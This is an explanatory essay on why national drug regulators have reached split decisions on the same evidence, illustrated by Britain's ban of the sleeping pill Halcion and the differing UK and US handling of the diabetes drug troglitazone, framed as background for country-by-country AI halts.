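# Why national regulators split on withdrawing the same drug, and what that implies for national AI halts

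## How a drug is taken off one country's market and not another's

A company that wants to sell a medicine in several countries needs permission from several authorities. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants this permission, which it calls an approval. In Europe it is usually called a marketing authorisation, and the European Commission can grant a single one for the whole European Union on the advice of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The United Kingdom has its own regulator, which was the Medicines Control Agency (MCA) until 2003 and has been the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) since then. Each authority can withdraw its permission without the others, so a drug can be illegal to sell in one country and still on sale in another.

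A split decision occurs when two regulators have largely the same evidence at about the same time but disagree on whether a product may stay on the market. Drug regulators have split this way for decades. Their record has lately become relevant to AI, because governments may start halting AI systems (barring companies from offering, using or training them) one country at a time, without first agreeing on how much evidence of harm is enough.

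### What regulators learn after approval

A regulator approves a drug when it judges that the known benefits outweigh the known harms for the people who would use it. This judgement, called the benefit-risk balance, initially rests on rather few patients. *Drug Safety* (2006), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress, reports that FDA generally recommended testing a drug for long-term use against a non-life-threatening condition on 1,500 people, only 100 of them for a full year. Suppose such a drug kills one user in 10,000. The chance that it kills anyone in a test of 1,500 people is about 14 per cent, but if five million people then take it, it will kill about 500 of them.

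The first hint of such a harm usually comes from spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients or companies send in when they suspect a side effect. FDA received 1.2 million new reports in 2016, according to a count cited in the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. A cluster of similar reports is a safety signal, meaning information that suggests a harm not yet established. The reports cannot show how often the harm occurs, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported, and often nobody knows how many people took the drug. Wolfe, in *Testimony Advising the FDA to Withdraw Troglitazone (Rezulin)*, estimated that perhaps 10 per cent, or even 1 per cent, of cases reach FDA. Wolfe was campaigning for a ban at the time, but under-reporting is not in dispute.

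Reports of side effects are most useful for detecting a drug's harm when the illness is otherwise rare. Liver failure in a healthy 45-year-old stands out more than a heart attack in a 75-year-old with arthritis. According to GAO, FDA staff reviewed reports of heart trouble among users of the arthritis drug Vioxx in 2001 and concluded that they could not tell the drug's effect from the ordinary risks of age. Three years later, a clinical trial showed that Vioxx caused serious cardiovascular harm, and the company withdrew it.

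Observational studies use medical or insurance records to compare people who took a drug with people who did not, so researchers can estimate how often a harm occurs among ordinary patients. But the two groups also differ in other ways, which can skew the estimate. Observational studies had suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected against heart disease, but in 2002 a large trial found that it might raise the risk. The women who chose the hormones had probably been healthier and better educated to begin with.

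A randomised trial removes that problem by assigning the drug by chance, which makes it the best test of cause. But trials are usually too small to detect rare harms and too short to detect those that develop slowly, and they tend to leave out people with several illnesses. They are also expensive. GAO cited an estimate of $3 million to $7 million for one long-term safety trial, when FDA was spending about $1.1 million a year on all its contracts with outside safety researchers.

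Meta-analyses pool many trials, so that an event too rare to show up in any one of them may show up in the total. The result depends on which trials the analyst includes. If the original investigators were studying blood sugar and recorded heart attacks carelessly, pooling cannot correct their records. Two competent teams can pool much the same trials and reach different conclusions, so regulators can easily disagree about the evidence even without differences in law or politics.

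### The ladder of responses

The mildest action is a warning, normally a change to the drug's official labelling. FDA describes labelling as its primary tool for managing risk, and US rules require a new warning once there is reasonable evidence of a causal link, even if the link is unproven. Warnings are quick to issue, but doctors may not follow them. In 1998 FDA extended the list of patients who should not take Propulsid, a heartburn drug that could disturb the heart's rhythm, and the company wrote to 800,000 health professionals. GAO reported that researchers later found no significant fall in the percentage of users who should never have been given the drug.

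The next step is restriction, where the product stays on sale but the regulator narrows who may receive it or how. A suspension stops sales but allows the product to return if new data justify it. Revocation ends the licence.

Many drugs leave the market without a regulator ordering their removal. GAO counted ten safety withdrawals in the United States between 2000 and early 2006, and in all ten the company removed the drug itself. These removals are often less voluntary than they sound. The federal rule on *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, in the eCFR (the official online code of US regulations), lets FDA tell a company that a problem is serious enough to justify removing the drug, and ask it to give up its right to a hearing and pull the product. If the company agrees, FDA publishes a notice briefly summarizing each side's reasons.

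Such cases are hard to classify afterwards. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) separates drugs that companies discontinued from drugs that FDA withdrew. The difference matters legally because a discontinued drug generally keeps its approval and can return fairly easily, while a withdrawn one needs a new submission and review. Yet the paper lists Vioxx among the drugs FDA banned, although GAO clearly states that the company withdrew it. If specialists can misclassify a withdrawal, a table of withdrawal dates alone is poor evidence of what any regulator thought.

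### Powers in the United States

In the ordinary withdrawal procedure, the FDA must notify the company, state its grounds and offer a hearing. The grounds include evidence that the drug is unsafe in its approved use and new evidence that it is no longer *shown* to be safe, which is easier to establish. Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) notes that the drug can stay on sale during the proceedings.

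Congress let the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health", a power the secretary may not delegate. By the time of GAO's audit, the power had been used once, on phenformin, a diabetes pill that could cause a build-up of lactic acid in the blood, which was fatal in about half of cases. FDA's Bureau of Drugs began ordinary proceedings to withdraw phenformin in May 1977. The bureau estimated that these could take another six to twelve months and that between 10 and 700 people could die in the meantime. On July 25 the secretary suspended the approvals, ordering general sale to end within 90 days and keeping a limited supply for the few patients who needed the drug.

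Doctors and patients sued, arguing among other things that facts known for years could hardly amount to an emergency. In *Memorandum and Order*, Judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension. The judge held that a hazard was imminent if it was substantially likely to cause serious harm during the time the normal withdrawal process would take, even if it was not a crisis. It also did not matter that respectable scientists disagreed. The secretary's criteria also covered the risk to patients of losing the drug, the alternative treatments, and the likelihood that the drug would be withdrawn through that process anyway.

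That reading is generous to the government, but later secretaries were not quick to use it. When one of them, Margaret Heckler, considered two anti-inflammatory drugs that could cause fatal blood disorders, she compared their death rates with the estimated rate for phenformin. Their rates fell below the range that had been unacceptable for phenformin, and she asked for new labelling instead, as reported in the Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*.

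Vaccines and other biological products come under a different rule, 21 CFR 601.6, reproduced in FindLaw's *Suspension of license*. The FDA commissioner may suspend a licence given "reasonable grounds to believe" that a ground for revoking it exists and creates a danger to health. One such ground, listed in the eCFR's *Revocation of license*, is that the product is not safe and effective for all of its intended uses. The commissioner has delegated the power to suspend to the director of FDA's centre for biological products, as Prasad, then the director, noted in *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*. The head of one FDA centre can therefore stop a vaccine immediately, whereas stopping an ordinary drug immediately takes a cabinet secretary. After suspending a licence, FDA must either move to revoke it or, if the manufacturer agrees, hold off on revocation while the two sides settle the matter.

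The main American instrument for restricting a drug without withdrawing it is the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). FDA could only ask companies to run special safety programmes until a 2007 law let it require them. Under a REMS, FDA can limit prescribing to doctors with particular training, limit dispensing to certified pharmacies or hospitals, require a laboratory result before each supply, or require every patient to be enrolled in a registry. The Congressional Research Service notes that FDA can use such limits to approve a drug it would otherwise have to keep off the market. Similarly, a regulator that can control the use of a drug already on sale this tightly has less need to withdraw it.

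### Powers in the European Union

Europe has two kinds of drug licence. The European Commission grants central authorisations, which are valid in every member state. Each country's own regulator grants national authorisations, which are common for older drugs.

In the EU, a safety review of a centrally authorised product is called a referral. EMA's *Ixchiq* (2025) records that the Commission requested one for a chikungunya vaccine in May 2025, under Article 20 of Regulation 726/2004. EMA's safety committee made its recommendation on July 10, and its committee for human medicines adopted an opinion on July 24. On September 12 the Commission issued a decision that bound all member states. A temporary restriction protected older people during the review. EMA's committees supply the scientific judgement and the Commission makes the legal decision, whereas FDA does both. The safety committee dates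 only from 2012; in earlier cases the human medicines committee did the work alone. Referrals also exist for nationally authorised drugs, under a separate directive.

If urgent action is essential to protect health, a member state may suspend a product's use on its own territory without waiting for the European review, provided that it informs the Commission and EMA by the next working day. The review then settles the product's legal position for all member states. The EU therefore has a procedure for ending a split between two of its members, but there is none for a split between the EU and the United States. Even within the EU, a Commission decision cannot make a health ministry buy or recommend a product.

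### Powers in the United Kingdom

Britain's powers date from the Medicines Act 1968, which made ministers the "licensing authority". The MCA, and later the MHRA, exercised that role for them. The authority could vary, suspend or revoke a licence, normally after consulting an expert committee and hearing the company. It could also suspend a licence immediately, for up to three months, where safety required it.

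Britain joined the European Community in 1973, but this changed little for two decades because the European committee's opinions were not binding. From 1995 the European Commission granted and withdrew central authorisations for all member states, including Britain. Britain kept control of its national licences, subject to European referrals, and had the same emergency power as any other member state. Since January 2021 the MHRA has decided alone for Great Britain, under 2012 regulations that replaced most of the 1968 Act. Northern Ireland stayed under the EU's central authorisations until 2025. Britain's power to decide differently from other countries was therefore not the same in 1991 or 2010 as it is today, and it also changed between those two dates.

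### Three tests for a real split

Two regulators' differing decisions on a drug should count as a split on shared evidence only if the regulators were answering the same question, at the same time, with the same data. Withdrawal dates alone don't establish any of these conditions.

Suppose a painkiller leaves the market in Country A in March 2010 and in Country B in March 2013. The gap could have several causes besides a bolder regulator in A. A's regulator may have acted on forty cases of liver failure from its own hospitals that B's regulator never received. Or both regulators may have had the forty cases from the start, but B's did not open a review until February 2013 and stopped the drug a month later. In that case, nobody in B 
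looked at the evidence in 2010 and chose to keep the drug. Or A may have allowed the painkiller to be sold over the counter for headaches, while B allowed it only for cancer pain in hospitals. The regulators would then have been weighing the same harm against different benefits, and both could be right. The company may also have left Country A because sales were poor, in which case A's regulator made no decision.

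There is a true split only if B's regulator reviewed the forty cases in the spring of 2010, considered the same kind of patient, and kept the drug on sale.

Real cases meet these tests only to a degree. Two agencies with identical files can still hold different evidence if one of them has reanalyzed the data. The U.S. Code (2011), in its provisions on REMS, counts a "new analysis of existing information" as new safety information, and FDA said it grasped the size of phenformin's risk only after reexamining old data. Regulators also consider each other's decisions. Corcoran lists Norway and Canada having already stopped marketing the drug among the reasons for the 1977 suspension. The second regulator to decide has the first decision as additional evidence, so a gap of a few weeks between decisions is a much better sign of disagreement than a gap of two years, even if no new study has appeared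 in between.

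## Triazolam: banned in Britain from 1991, kept in the United States

Triazolam, which the American company Upjohn sold as Halcion, is a sleeping pill in the benzodiazepine family, which includes Valium. Half of a dose leaves the blood within two to three hours, so users tended to wake without the grogginess that older pills caused, and Halcion became one of Upjohn's best-selling drugs. Dutch regulators approved it in 1977 and British regulators in 1978. In the United States, FDA's first medical reviewer of the drug decided in January 1977 that Upjohn had not shown it to be safe, and wanted its effect on memory investigated. FDA turned it down three times before approving it in November 1982. Much of this history comes from the Institute of Medicine's *Halcion* (1997), a review that FDA commissioned from outside experts.

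### How the drug came under review

The dispute over triazolam began in the Netherlands, where the approved dose was 1 mg, four times the maximum that European and American advisers later settled on. In 1979 the psychiatrist C. van der Kroef described patients on Halcion with depression, anxiety, memory loss and hallucinations. The Dutch regulator suspended the drug that August, although van der Kroef never disclosed the underlying records. The regulator then opened talks on new labelling, restricted use and further studies, but Upjohn withdrew the drug rather than accept such terms. Halcion returned to the Dutch market in August 1990, according to the Pink Sheet (1991), fourteen months before Britain removed it.

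Doses had fallen in the meantime. The FDA had approved doses of 0.25 mg and 0.5 mg, but France withdrew the 0.5 mg tablet in 1987 and Upjohn stopped making it in 1988. Britain had licensed 0.25 mg and 0.125 mg tablets.

The new evidence in 1991 concerned Study 321, a 1972 trial in which Upjohn tested how well prisoners tolerated the drug. The trial's summary tables left out some of the side effects the prisoners had reported. Upjohn told regulators about the errors in June 1991. Hall (1993) reported in *Sleeping pill ban 'a surprise'* that the errors had come to light through an American court case. The best-known case at the time was that of Ilo Grundberg, who had killed her 83-year-old mother in Utah while taking Halcion. The murder charge failed after court-appointed psychiatrists blamed the drug, and Upjohn settled Grundberg's suit against it in August 1991.

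Upjohn called the omissions a transcription error. A BBC documentary accused the company of dishonesty, but a British court later rejected the charges, according to The Pharma Letter's *Upjohn wins UK Halcion libel case*. Regulators therefore had a file with real mistakes but no established fraud.

Accounts differ on what prompted the British review. The Institute of Medicine credits Upjohn's disclosure. The European Court of Justice's *Upjohn Ltd v The Licensing Authority established by the Medicines Act 1968* (1999) states that the MCA learned of the Utah killing from a newspaper in July 1991. But Hansard (1991), the official parliamentary record, shows that a minister told Parliament in May that the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the MCA, was already examining an American study of higher doses. The committee was therefore looking at the drug before anyone in government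 knew about Study 321.

### Britain's ban and the other decisions

On October 2, 1991, Britain suspended the licences for Halcion (triazolam) for three months, and kept renewing the suspension until 1993. The health department said that memory loss and depression were much more frequent with triazolam than with other sleeping pills. It cited 390 reports of adverse reactions, 161 of them psychiatric, according to Deseret News' *Britain bans Halcion and related drugs* (1991). Pharmacists in Great Britain had dispensed about 2.1 million triazolam prescriptions in 1990.

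The reports alone do not explain the timing of the ban. Hansard records a minister telling Parliament in 1983 that the committee already had 222 of them. If the two counts are comparable, more than half of the 390 were over eight years old. In October 1991 the health minister Virginia Bottomley said that the earlier evidence had not shown a significant hazard at British doses, and that evidence which "only recently became available" had changed the committee's advice (Hansard, *Psychotropic Drugs*).

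Norway, Finland, Argentina and Jamaica withdrew the drug within two weeks of Britain. They acted so quickly that they were probably relying more on Britain's judgement than on their own reviews. New Zealand removed the 0.25 mg tablet but kept the 0.125 mg one. Canada shortened the recommended course from 21 days to 14 and set a maximum of 0.25 mg a day, as the Pink Sheet's *Halcion in Canada* reported.

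France and the Netherlands referred the matter to the European Community's advisory committee on medicines, a forerunner of the EMA committee described earlier. On October 16 the committee's drug-safety group heard from Upjohn and the MCA. The committee announced the same day that it saw no apparent evidence of new risks at recommended doses. It asked for stricter labelling and packs of no more than seven tablets. In December it formally opposed a total ban. *Halcion 125 micrograms Tablets*, from Ireland's regulator, the HPRA, lists the lower dose as still on the market.

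Britain's advisers also disagreed with each other. The Medicines Commission, a separate advisory body, wanted to revoke only the 0.25 mg licence, but in July 1992 the MCA proposed revoking all of them. This gave Upjohn the right to a hearing before a panel called the Persons Appointed, which concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks at both doses. The licensing authority rejected that conclusion and revoked all the licences on June 9, 1993. The European committee was due to meet about five weeks later to consider comments on a draft that would have kept the drug on sale. Upjohn sued, and in 1999 the European Court of Justice held that Britain did not have to wait for a non-binding opinion and that European law did not require national courts to redo the regulator's scientific assessment.

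The split is hard to attribute to different evidence. Two weeks after the suspension, the British regulator presented its case to the European committee with FDA representatives present, and the committee was not persuaded. Two British bodies reviewed the drug after the Committee on Safety of Medicines did, and neither supported a total ban.

### What the American reviews found

In November 1991 the FDA and Upjohn agreed on new labelling and packaging to encourage lower doses and shorter use. The FDA also had Upjohn re-enter the original case reports from 116 trials into a new database, which FDA staff checked against the paper records. Upjohn assigned almost 150 people to the work, according to the Pink Sheet's *UPJOHN's HALCION* (1992).

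For an advisory meeting in May 1992, FDA analysed 25 of these trials, which had compared triazolam with a placebo or with flurazepam, an older benzodiazepine, in people with insomnia. It counted the patients who dropped out because of side effects.

| Patients who dropped out because of side effects | Triazolam | Flurazepam | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose (triazolam up to 0.25 mg) | 7.0% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
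| High dose (triazolam up to 0.6 mg) | 14.1% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| Trials of up to two weeks | 7.6% | 6.6% | 7.0% |
| Trials of four weeks or more | 20.6% | 12.7% | 6.6% |

In the longer trials, psychiatric side effects led 10.6 per cent of triazolam patients to drop out, against 4.1 per cent on flurazepam and 1.5 per cent on placebo. The advisers unanimously concluded that Halcion was safe and effective under the new labelling, at doses of 0.25 mg for most adults and 0.125 mg for the elderly.

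The apparently reassuring low-dose figures come from few people. Of the 272 patients on low doses, 183 were in trials of elderly people, so the comparison mixes the effect of dose with that of age, as the Institute of Medicine pointed out. Only 89 younger adults took the dose the advisers were endorsing for them, and only 54 of those took it for as long as four weeks. Fourteen of the 54 had psychiatric side effects, as did eight of the 27 people on flurazepam in the same trial, but these groups are too small to settle much either way.

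Public Citizen, the consumer group for which Sidney Wolfe campaigned, petitioned for a ban in July. The Pink Sheet's *HRG CALLS FOR HALCION WITHDRAWAL* (1992) reported the group's complaint that the advisers had not discussed Study 321 or Britain's reasons for acting.

FDA staff disagreed about the spontaneous reports. Before 1988 the agency had received 174 reports of amnesia with Halcion and three with temazepam, a rival sleeping pill, though doctors had prescribed Halcion less than twice as often. FDA's epidemiologists considered this a safety signal, while the division responsible for the drug suspected that publicity had inflated the numbers. Yi Tsong, an FDA statistician, adjusted for publicity, time on the market and companies' reporting habits, and still found that Halcion's reporting rate for amnesia up to 1991 was 28 times temazepam's. But the adjusted ratio for seizures was 26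 to 1. Halcion is a benzodiazepine, a class of drugs that prevents seizures, so the Institute of Medicine took this ratio as a sign that the reports might be distorted. Stopping a benzodiazepine abruptly can cause seizures, though, which makes the ratio weaker evidence of distortion than it seems.

An FDA task force reviewed the case between 1994 and 1996. It found triazolam safe and effective as labelled, but concluded that FDA should have referred its concerns about Upjohn's conduct to the Justice Department, as The Pharma Letter's *FDA says Upjohn needs probe on Halcion conduct* reported. It also recommended an independent scientific review, which the Institute of Medicine carried out. FDA rejected Public Citizen's petition in August 1997, three months before the Institute published its report.

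The Institute's committee worked from summaries rather than original case records. It reanalysed the 25 trials with a model that allowed for differences between trials, and counted all psychiatric side effects, not just those that made people drop out. Among younger adults taking about 0.5 mg of triazolam, 12 per cent had such effects, against 9 per cent on placebo. In the trials that compared triazolam with flurazepam, the rates were 15 per cent for triazolam and 10 per cent for flurazepam. Among elderly patients taking 0.25 mg, the rates were 13 per cent for triazolam and 12 per cent for placebo, and in the flurazepam trials, 20 per cent for triazolam and 12 per cent for flurazepam. None of these differences was statistically significant.

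Some individual effects rose with dose. Nervousness affected 4 per cent of people on placebo, 2 per cent of those on 0.125 mg of triazolam, 7 per cent at 0.25 mg and 10 per cent at 0.5 mg. Memory problems stood out only in long, high-dose trials, where 11 of 119 patients on triazolam reported them, compared with one of 97 on flurazepam.

The committee also had a trial that no regulator had seen in 1991. Upjohn had randomly assigned about 8,200 people to triazolam or temazepam, starting at the newly recommended doses, and interviewed them over four weeks. There were 12 possible cases of hallucinations, amnesia, suicide attempts and similar events in the triazolam group and 11 in the temazepam group. A study of British general practice records also found similar rates, with 16.3 per cent of triazolam patients and 18.8 per cent of temazepam patients having one of the psychiatric problems it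 searched for. The researchers never published that study, and the committee could find out little about how they had done it.

The committee said it was confident that Halcion was safe when used as labelled. It could not fully explain the amnesia reports, but suspected that some came from people who took too much for too long. Such use appeared common in a Canadian survey from the mid-1980s, in which users had been taking the drug for 1.7 years on average and about half of those whose dose was known took 0.5 mg. The Institute of Medicine found no data on whether such long use was safe or effective.

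### Permissive and precautionary readings

The sociologist John Abraham argues that the reviewers' attitude to risk shaped how they read the data as well as what they decided. A permissive reviewer gives the benefit of the doubt to the drug, and a precautionary one gives it to the patient. In *Drug safety and the safety of patients*, Abraham accuses FDA's 1992 advisers of a double standard, because they relied on anecdotes from practice when trials gave weak evidence that the drug worked, but wanted trials to confirm reports of harm from practice. He also says that the advisers and the Institute of Medicine avoided the question of real-world safety by judging the drug only when used as labelled.

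It is harder to show that the Institute applied a double standard. It reanalysed trials to decide whether the drug worked, and gave trials priority on safety too. Still, it called the evidence of benefit at 0.125 mg in the elderly "limited but adequate", while "strongly suggestive" evidence of harm from the spontaneous reports did not change its verdict. Triazolam also had the higher rate of psychiatric effects in all four of its comparisons, though none of the differences was significant. A regulator that requires proof of harm would treat these results as no finding, while one that requires proof of safety would see a risk that the trials were too small to rule out. So Abraham is right that a regulator's attitude affects how it reads the evidence, before it reaches a decision.

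His complaint about the label also has merit. FDA had asked the Institute about different doses and durations, "including" those on the label, and the Institute's favourable verdict covered only the labelled use. But the committee openly documented the overuse, called for studies of it, and thought the problem might be common to all sleeping pills. If so, banning one would move patients to another that they would also take for too long. The large trial comparing triazolam with temazepam strengthens this reply considerably, although it ran for only four weeks and came too late to count against Britain's decision in 1991.

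Why was FDA, of all agencies, the permissive one? Abraham and Sheppard, in *International Comparative Analysis and Explanation in Medical Sociology*, call this the Halcion anomaly, since people often think of FDA as more demanding than its British counterparts. Abraham and Sheppard (1999), in *Complacent and conflicting scientific expertise in British and American drug regulation*, offer six factors:

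- how far regulators trusted the company
- which data they selected
- the medical disciplines that influenced them
- organisational and professional interests
- expert advisers' conflicts of interest
- the growth of a state that favoured lighter regulation

They do not make Britain the hero, and find both agencies complacent by technical standards that the agencies themselves later accepted.

FDA's epidemiologists and its drug reviewers read the same reports differently, which fits the view that a reviewer's discipline matters. But the Institute's scientific review cannot show whether conflicts of interest or political climate swayed anyone, and one drug is not enough to tell which of the six factors mattered. The anomaly may also be smaller than it seems, because FDA was strict at the approval stage, holding Halcion back for four years after Britain had approved it. An agency that wants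 a great deal of evidence before it changes anything can be slow both to approve a drug and to remove it.

### Did a lower dose change the question?

A defender of FDA could argue that the two countries were deciding different things. Most of the alarming trial results came from 0.5 mg doses or from weeks of use, whereas FDA was judging 0.25 mg for seven to ten days. On this view, the Americans had already removed the dangerous product and were keeping a milder one.

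That is a good answer to critics who cite the 20.6 per cent dropout rate against FDA, but it does not explain the split with Britain. Britain had no 0.5 mg tablet to withdraw, because its licensed tablets had been 0.25 mg or less from the start, and by 1991 both regulators were judging much the same dose. Britain could have kept only the 0.125 mg tablet, as New Zealand did and the Medicines Commission advised, but it refused.

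The regulators' remaining disagreement was over how far to rely on the label. FDA's decision assumed that doctors and patients would largely follow it. That assumption had little support even then, and it later proved a poor one for Propulsid. Pharmacists were supposed to dispense no more than ten tablets at a time. Yet when FDA's advisers met to discuss the Institute's report, they backed its conclusions and added that people were clearly still taking Halcion for longer than recommended, according to The Pharma Letter's *More studies needed for P&U's Halcion*.

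## Troglitazone: gone from Britain in 1997, sold in the United States until 2000

The FDA again relied on a label for troglitazone, a pill for type 2 diabetes that occasionally caused liver failure. This time the label told doctors to test patients' blood for early signs of liver damage. British sales ended on December 1, 1997, after two months, while American sales continued until March 21, 2000.

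People with type 2 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that controls blood sugar, or respond to it poorly. Most older pills made the pancreas release more insulin. Troglitazone, the first thiazolidinedione to go on sale, made the body respond better to the insulin it had. The Japanese company Sankyo developed it and sold it in Japan. Warner-Lambert sold it in the United States as Rezulin, and Glaxo Wellcome in Britain as Romozin.

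FDA approved the drug on January 29, 1997, after the first six-month review it had granted a diabetes pill. The original medical reviewer, John Gueriguian, had judged the drug unfit for approval and warned that it might harm the liver. FDA took him off the review after Warner-Lambert complained about his language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Rise and Fall of the Killer Drug Rezulin* (2000). The newspaper's own earlier articles had led FDA to reassess the drug in 1999.

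Warner-Lambert's trials had already shown signs of liver damage. Of 2,510 patients who took troglitazone, 48 (1.9 per cent) had at least three times the normal upper limit of ALT, an enzyme that leaks into the blood from injured liver cells, compared with 0.6 per cent of patients on placebo. Five of the 48 had more than twenty times the limit, though they recovered once their doctors stopped the drug. Wolfe later complained that the FDA's advisory committee hardly discussed the liver before unanimously backing approval, and that the company's briefing papers had described important enzyme rises as about equally common in the troglitazone and placebo groups.

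### Two responses to the first deaths

On October 10, 1997, just as Glaxo was launching the drug in Britain, Warner-Lambert told FDA about the first liver failures. By October 21 there were 35 reports of liver injury, including one death and one transplant. FDA's *REZULIN LABELING CHANGES* (November 3, 1997) advised doctors to test liver enzymes within the first month or two of treatment and every three months for the rest of the first year. FDA expected few if any patients to suffer permanent damage if they stopped the drug when their enzymes rose.

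The reports then multiplied. By late November the British government had received 135 reports of serious liver damage, 110 from the United States and 25 from Japan, and knew of six deaths, but none of the patients was British.

Murray Lumpkin, the deputy director of FDA's drug centre, wrote in an email on November 26 that the British believed most of the deaths and serious injuries came after more than three months of treatment. This made the drug look considerably more dangerous. *Diabetes drug withdrawn* (Laurance, 1997) gave Glaxo's count of 370,000 patients who had taken it for that long. *FDA issues warnings for Rezulin* (1998) reported that about 800,000 people in the United States and Japan had taken it at all. If nearly all the cases came from the 370,000 long-term users, their risk of serious liver damage was about 1 in 2,800 rather than 1 in 6,000. More users were also passing three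 months of treatment every week, so more cases were likely.

On December 1 Glaxo announced that it was withdrawing Romozin. The same day, the FDA and Warner-Lambert told American doctors to test patients before treatment, monthly for the first six months, and every two months for the rest of the first year.

Warner-Lambert (1997) wrote to doctors that Glaxo had only "temporarily" suspended marketing and had experience with just 5,000 patients, compared with over 600,000 in the United States. That comparison was irrelevant because the British were relying on the American and Japanese cases. The company added that doctors would be "reassured" to know that recent reports did not indicate a greater danger than before. FDA had not reviewed the letter. In a reply to Representative Henry Waxman, FDA (1999) said it had objected to the letter for playing down the liver damage and had asked the company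 to write again, which it did two weeks later.

### Who stopped sales in Britain?

Glaxo said it was withdrawing the drug voluntarily while it examined the data, and The Pharma Letter also called the suspension voluntary. Business Week's *Rezulin* (1997) added that Glaxo acted "after consultation with its regulators". Other accounts give the MCA a larger role. One later medical review says the MCA requested the withdrawal, and *With demise of Rezulin, FDA suggests alternatives* says "medical authorities" pulled the drug, though it also misdates the event by a year.

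Lumpkin's email is better evidence than any of these because it dates from five days before the announcement. British officials had clearly analysed the cases by then, and FDA knew a withdrawal was coming. According to the Los Angeles Times, those officials had concluded that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits. Most likely, the MCA made its view clear and Glaxo acted on it, much as American companies usually remove a drug before FDA orders them to. It is unknown whether the MCA would have suspended the licence if Glaxo had refused.

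Glaxo had little reason to refuse. Its shares rose by 40 pence on the day of the announcement, while Warner-Lambert's fell by $26.50, or nearly a fifth. Analysts thought that Warner-Lambert had more at stake, since the drug's potential revenue was twice as high in America as in Europe. If Warner-Lambert had held the British licence, it might well have fought the MCA, as Upjohn did over Halcion.

The December 1997 split was therefore partly between two companies that held licences for the same drug. The FDA decided to keep troglitazone on sale, but no British authority had to order sales to stop.

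Britain was assessing the drug for other European countries, so Glaxo's withdrawal also kept it off their markets. Japan, however, kept the drug on sale. New Zealand approved it as late as January 2000, according to Scoop's *Distribution of Rezulin Under Review* (2000), although Warner-Lambert never marketed it there.

### March 1999: Britain refuses, an American committee accepts

March 1999 offers a cleaner comparison, because by then the MCA had to give a formal answer too.

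Troglitazone had meanwhile killed a volunteer in a government trial. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, was testing whether the drug could prevent diabetes in people at high risk. Audrey LaRue Jones, a 55-year-old teacher, was otherwise healthy when she joined and had regular liver tests, but she died of liver failure in May 1998. NIH stopped giving volunteers the drug within three weeks. FDA kept it on sale for people who already had diabetes, and in July it extended monthly liver tests from six months to eight. Both decisions could have been right, since a volunteer without diabetes has less to gain from the drug than a patient who has it.

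Glaxo now wanted to bring the drug back to Britain, with more frequent liver tests. In September 1998 an MCA doctor wrote to ask Lumpkin for any new data showing that troglitazone had benefits over other diabetes pills. FDA replied in October that it had no recent data of that kind. At a video conference, a British official told FDA staff that the drug's benefits were "nothing that isn't already there with other drugs".

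Glaxo then announced that the MCA had rejected its application, as BioCentury's *Glaxo Wellcome regulatory update* (1999) reported. The Los Angeles Times dates the rejection to March 22, but *FDA panel says Rezulin should not be used as monotherapy* (1999) dates it to March 23.

FDA's advisory committee met on March 26. Its twelve members voted unanimously that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks when patients took it with other diabetes drugs, and 11 to 1 that they did when patients took it with insulin, according to California Healthline's *REZULIN*. They voted 8 to 4 to advise FDA to stop approving it as a patient's only treatment. Three members had received money from Warner-Lambert or an affiliate, and FDA had waived its conflict-of-interest rules for them, but the first two votes would have gone the same way without them.

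The committee had heard conflicting evidence. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, presented 43 confirmed liver failures, 28 of them fatal, and estimated that 1 in 1,800 patients would develop liver failure within six months. Robert Zerbe of Warner-Lambert put the risk at 1 in 45,000. A speaker for the American Diabetes Association called the drug invaluable for people who could not control their blood sugar with other treatments. But Wolfe pointed out that Group Health Cooperative, a Seattle health plan with about 450,000 patients, had never put troglitazone on its list of drugs. Jules Hirsch, a committee member, said almost no meeting there had ever confounded him so much.

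Both authorities had the earlier case reports, and they had discussed the drug with each other. Graham presented his analysis only after the British refusal, so the MCA may not have seen it. If it hadn't, the Americans kept the drug on the market despite more alarming evidence than the British had when they rejected it.

However, the two bodies faced slightly different questions. The MCA had to decide whether to admit a drug that no British patient was taking, and Glaxo had to show what the drug would add. The American committee was considering whether to take away a drug from hundreds of thousands of users, some of whom had done badly on other treatments. This difference matters, but the two bodies still disagreed. The MCA could presumably have readmitted troglitazone for patients who had done badly on other drugs, but it refused to.

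FDA largely followed its committee. In *NEW LABELING AND USE CHANGES FOR REZULIN* (June 16, 1999), the agency said that doctors should no longer start patients on troglitazone alone. It also approved a new use for the drug, in combination with metformin and a sulfonylurea (an older type of pill that stimulates the pancreas), for patients whose diabetes those two drugs did not control.

### Why the liver tests failed

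The Los Angeles Times listed the liver-failure deaths known at each change in the testing advice.

| Date | Recommended liver tests | Deaths known |
|---|---|---|
| November 3, 1997 | Within the first two months, then every three months in the first year | 1 |
| December 1, 1997 | Monthly for six months, then every two months in the first year | 4 |
| July 28, 1998 | Monthly for eight months, then every two months in the first year | 21 |
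| June 16, 1999 | Monthly for the first year, then quarterly | 35 |

The speed with which patients' livers failed is stronger evidence than the rising death count that testing did not work. The count alone does not prove it, because deaths accumulate for as long as people take a dangerous drug, and there might have been more without the tests.

A test can protect a patient only if it is done after liver enzymes rise and before the damage becomes irreversible. Suppose a patient's liver goes from normal to beyond recovery in ten days. The chance that a test falls within those ten days is one in three if the patient is tested every 30 days, and one in nine if tested every 90 days. Even then, the doctor must get the result and stop the drug before the ten days are over.

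Graham's cases suggested that such rapid failures were common. Enzyme levels gave a clear warning in only 12 of the 43 cases, and those 12 patients went from a normal reading to irreversible liver failure in 4 to 34 days, according to *Troglitazone to remain on shelves for now*. Graham told the committee that monthly tests might miss up to 75 per cent of liver failures.

Graham, Green and colleagues (2003), in *Troglitazone-induced liver failure*, later examined all 94 cases reported to the FDA, 89 of them acute. In 19 of the acute cases, the liver went from normal to irreversibly injured within a month. The timing in the other 70 was unknown, but those patients were otherwise so similar to the 19 that the researchers thought most had probably deteriorated just as fast.

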